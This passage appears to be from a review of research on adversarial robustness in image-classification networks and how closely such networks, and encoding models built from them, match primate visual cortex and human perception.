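The improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT recordings used in training. Either the networks had become more like IT only for the objects in the recordings, or a closer match to IT does not protect a network in general. Dapello and colleagues call for larger sets of recordings, which could help decide between these explanations.

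The content of the recordings may also matter less than it seems. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, point out that most earlier work of this kind trained networks on data from V1, and that noise with similar statistics produced comparable gains. An additional training target can help by stopping a network from fitting its labelled photographs too closely, even if the target contains no information about vision. The noise result concerns V1 and may not hold for IT. A good control would be to train the same network on IT responses assigned to the wrong images. Jain and colleagues extended the approach to recordings from V1, V4 and IT together.

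Brain data may make networks more robust by leading them to rely on coarser detail, which a faint perturbation disturbs less. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* also found that guiding networks with neural data made them more robust, but this advantage could be separated from the scale of detail the networks relied on. Reliance on coarse detail is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

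Adversarial training can also improve a network's match to the brain, at least in V1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* compared robust and ordinary networks of two designs. In both designs, the robust networks predicted the responses of macaque V1 cells better, and the range of coarse and fine detail their units responded to best was closer to that of the cells. The improvement came with particular types and sizes of training perturbation. V1 lies at the other end of the ventral stream from IT, so the result doesn't show that robust networks have more brain-like representations of objects.

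### Do brain-like networks tend to be robust?

Hoak and colleagues looked for a general relationship across 144 networks. They took each network's results on 105 Brain-Score tests and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack. They limited perturbations to 1 brightness step because the usual larger ones would have left many of the networks with almost no correct answers. The table gives the share of the variance in robust accuracy that each kind of average score explained.

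| Average score | Up to 0.25 steps | Up to 0.5 steps | Up to 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

For brain recordings, the highest figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. At 1 brightness step, none of the three relationships was statistically significant. Engineering tests, which mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, distorted or unusual pictures, were the best predictor of resistance to the smallest perturbations, ahead of a network's average resemblance to a brain.

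In an earlier version of the study, with 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues found somewhat stronger relationships, with maximum figures of 13%, 7.1% and 27% for the same three averages. The relationships weakened as the team added networks, so their strength seems to depend on which networks the sample includes.

Some individual tests predicted robust accuracy better than the averages did. Among the neural tests, matches to V4 and IT were the best predictors for small and medium perturbations, and a match to V2 responses to natural textures was the best for the largest. Tests based on fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations. Networks that named objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted were also more robust, even to the largest perturbations. Robustness to small perturbations was also higher in networks that, like people, did worse when the parts of a silhouette were in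 the wrong places.

These findings make sense, because faint perturbations can imitate texture more easily than they can move an outline. But Hoak and colleagues calculated 315 correlations, one for each test at each of three perturbation sizes. Even if none of the tests were related to robustness, about 16 correlations would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The individual results are therefore better treated as suggestions for experiments than as a list of what makes networks robust.

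Hoak and colleagues go further and conclude that particular kinds of alignment lead to robustness, so engineers could train for them. Comparing networks that are already trained can't establish this. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which could have raised both their robust accuracy and their scores on certain alignment tests. Suppose 120 ordinary networks score around 0.30 on a brain test, while 24 adversarially trained ones score around 0.35 and are far more robust. The score and robustness will then correlate across all 144 networks, even if they are unrelated within each group. When Hoak and colleagues arranged the networks by their test results, the robust ones did form a tight cluster.

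A more favourable result comes from *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which examined whether networks that recognise objects better in unfamiliar conditions also predict neural responses better. Of the measures of such recognition, only robustness to adversarial attacks indicated how well a network predicted neural responses to naturalistic images. This fits the finding that adversarial training improves the match to V1, but here too, other differences between the networks could have contributed.

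### Where successful perturbations fall

A network can be hard to fool and still rely on parts of a picture that people ignore. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) therefore measured both how large a perturbation had to be to change the label in 283 networks and whether it fell on the parts that people use to recognise the object. For each of 1,000 photographs, they correlated the perturbation with a map of those parts from ClickMe, a collection based on people's judgments. The maps often highlight animals' faces and the wheels of cars.

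More accurate networks took larger perturbations to fool, with a correlation of 0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and perturbation size. But these perturbations overlapped less with the parts of the picture that people use, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and overlap. MixNet-L, which was 79% accurate, had an average overlap of 0.38. The most accurate network, a large vision transformer that was 90% accurate, had an overlap of −0.15, so its perturbations tended to be stronger where the picture mattered less to people.

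The perturbations needed to fool that transformer were about as large as those needed to fool adversarially trained networks. However, each attack used only three search steps, and a longer search might have found smaller perturbations. The adversarially trained networks overlapped moderately with the human maps but were much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Linsley and colleagues then tried to improve both measures by giving 14 networks an additional training target. The pixels that most affected a network's answer had to match the human maps. Fooling a ResNet-50 trained this way took an average perturbation of 14.69 on the study's scale, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the network trained on the maps was 14% more accurate. The perturbations that fooled networks trained on the maps also overlapped more with the parts people use than those for any other network.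 One such perturbation distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture untouched.

Teaching a network to use the parts of a picture that people use can therefore make it harder to fool, even if it never trains on perturbed pictures. Linsley and colleagues also argue that perturbing those parts is likely to affect people too, so the perturbation would no longer fool only the machine. But the overlap measures only where a perturbation falls, and a little noise on a monkey's face may leave the face recognisable.

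### Small changes that move a model of the brain

Two encoding models can predict the brain's responses to photographs equally well but react very differently to a slight change in a photograph. McNeal and Ratan Murty looked for such differences using fMRI data from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures. They fitted 14 networks, along with several robust versions of ResNet-50, to brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or scenes. Prediction accuracy hardly differed between designs.

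For each voxel, the researchers then measured the model's sensitivity, the largest change in the predicted response that a small perturbation could produce. Guo and colleagues had made a similar measurement for sites in a monkey's IT. Most of the perturbations were limited to a size that people in a pilot test could not detect. The predictions changed sharply for the ordinary networks and much less for the robust ones. Shuffled perturbations of the same strength had almost no effect. Fitting a network to brain data had not removed its weakness to small perturbations, so the sensitivity measure distinguished models that the usual prediction score could not.

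The models also differed in which pattern of pixel changes affected them most. A perturbation made for one ordinary network had little effect on the others. Perturbations made for robust networks transferred better, especially to other robust networks. If all the models had captured the same features of the brain's response, they should have been sensitive to much the same changes.

McNeal and Ratan Murty enlarged the perturbations until each had the same effect on the model it was made for. Those made for robust networks then became meaningful to people. Perturbations meant to raise the face area's response made pictures more face-like, those for the body area emphasised body parts, and those for the scene area turned people into parts of the background. The changes made for ordinary networks remained invisible, even those for BLIP2, the most stable of these networks.

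However, the study didn't record brain responses to the perturbed pictures. It shows how the models differ from one another, but the claim that robust ones are closer to the brain depends on the assumption that brain activity hardly responds to changes people can't see. That assumption may be too strong, since Guo and colleagues found that single IT sites in a monkey were about as sensitive as units in robust networks. This similarity still counts in favour of robust networks.

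Stronger evidence comes from experiments that show the altered pictures to animals. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) made subtle changes to pictures to push activity in IT towards patterns chosen in advance. According to McNeal and Ratan Murty, this work relied on robust networks trained with neural data. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues, in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neural activity than ordinary ones. Robust networks therefore seem better than ordinary ones at predicting how visual cortex will respond to small changes in a given picture.

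### Near a photograph and far from it

This advantage may not extend to comparisons between different pictures. When Qian and colleagues compared how networks and monkeys separated categories across many unperturbed pictures, adversarial training did not raise the networks' decision variable correlation with V4 and IT. A network can respond to a slight change in a picture of a car much as the brain does, but still differ from the brain in which cars it represents as most similar to chairs.

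Suppose two photographs of different objects differ by 80 brightness steps in every input value, and a program blends one into the other. Adversarial training with a limit of 4 steps trains the network to keep the first label for the first 5% of the way and the second label for the last 5%. The label has to change somewhere in the remaining 90%, which this training does not directly constrain. Two equally robust networks can therefore switch labels at quite different points, and both points may differ from where people would switch.

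Reznik and colleagues explain their results this way. The 17 robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures agreed with one another on only 67.2% of the pictures, about as often as they agreed with people. In the study by Qian and colleagues, by contrast, robust networks closely resembled one another. Networks with similar training can evidently rank ordinary examples of a category in much the same way but disagree about unusual pictures, especially those chosen because they divided other robust networks.

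Adversarial training didn't improve decision variable correlation, but this is compatible with the finding that training networks on IT recordings made them more robust. Matching IT more closely may be one way to make a network robust, and adversarial training may be another that doesn't make its decisions more like a monkey's. Measuring decision variable correlation in networks trained on IT recordings would help to show whether their decisions resemble a monkey's more than those of adversarially trained networks do.

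Making a network's category boundaries more like people's probably requires training that affects its answers to images very different from the training photographs, as well as to similar ones. Reznik and colleagues suggest teaching networks what members of each category look like, in addition to how to tell the categories apart. Such networks matched people's answers best on small pictures of digits and objects, but no one has tested whether the approach would give more human-like boundaries across ImageNet's 1,000 categories.
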